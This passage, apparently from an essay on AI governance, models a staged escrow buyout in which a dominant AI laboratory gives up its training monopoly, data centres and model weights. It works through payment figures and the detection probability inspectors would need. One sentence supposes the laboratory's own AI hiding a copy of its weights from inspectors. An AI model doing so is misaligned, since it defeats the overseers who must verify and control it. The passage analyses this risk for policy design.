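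Owners who accepted all these terms might still doubt that the buyers would pay, so the founders could have a third party hold the money and release it when independent inspectors confirmed that the laboratory had given up its powers. They could build the fund from a small yearly charge on the laboratory's revenue, so that governments did not have to find the whole sum at once.

Whoever held the money would still have to obey some government. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it held at a financial company in Belgium. So the laboratory's owners might want the fund spread among several countries. A dominant laboratory could also threaten those countries or break into the custodian's systems.

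### A staged payment

Suppose the founders of a fairly small AI laboratory had placed $100 billion with a third party. The laboratory's powers are worth $80 billion to its owners. It hands over the powers in four steps and receives part of the money after each. The figures are invented and exclude interest.

| Step completed | Payment | Value of powers still held | Money still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
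| None | None | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| Stops training new models and admits inspectors | $15 billion | $65 billion | $85 billion |
| Gives up its monopoly on training | $20 billion | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| Hands over its data centres | $25 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Hands over the weights and deletes its copies | $40 billion | None | None |

At every step the owners would gain more from the remaining payments than from keeping their remaining powers, so they have a reason to continue. If the founders instead paid $50 billion on signing, they would have only $50 billion left to offer owners who still held powers worth $80 billion. The owners could then keep the first payment and hand over nothing more.

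The laboratory has to stop training new models first because its powers could otherwise become more valuable during the handover. If a better model doubled the value of the powers it still held after the first step, from $65 billion to $130 billion, the remaining $85 billion would no longer cover them.

The last step is the hardest to check. Suppose the laboratory could secretly keep a copy of the weights worth $30 billion. If inspectors missed it, the owners would have the copy and the final $40 billion, or $70 billion altogether. If inspectors found it, they would lose both. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors find the copy. Cheating pays less than honesty when:

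(1 − *p*) × 70 < 40

The inspectors would therefore need a better than 43 per cent chance of finding the copy. That may be too much to expect when the copy fits on a few hard drives, especially if the laboratory's own AI had hidden it.

Moving $30 billion from the earlier payments to the last one would lower the required chance to 30 per cent. But the owners would then have been paid only $30 billion when they gave up their monopoly and data centres, and they would agree only if they trusted whoever held the other $70 billion.
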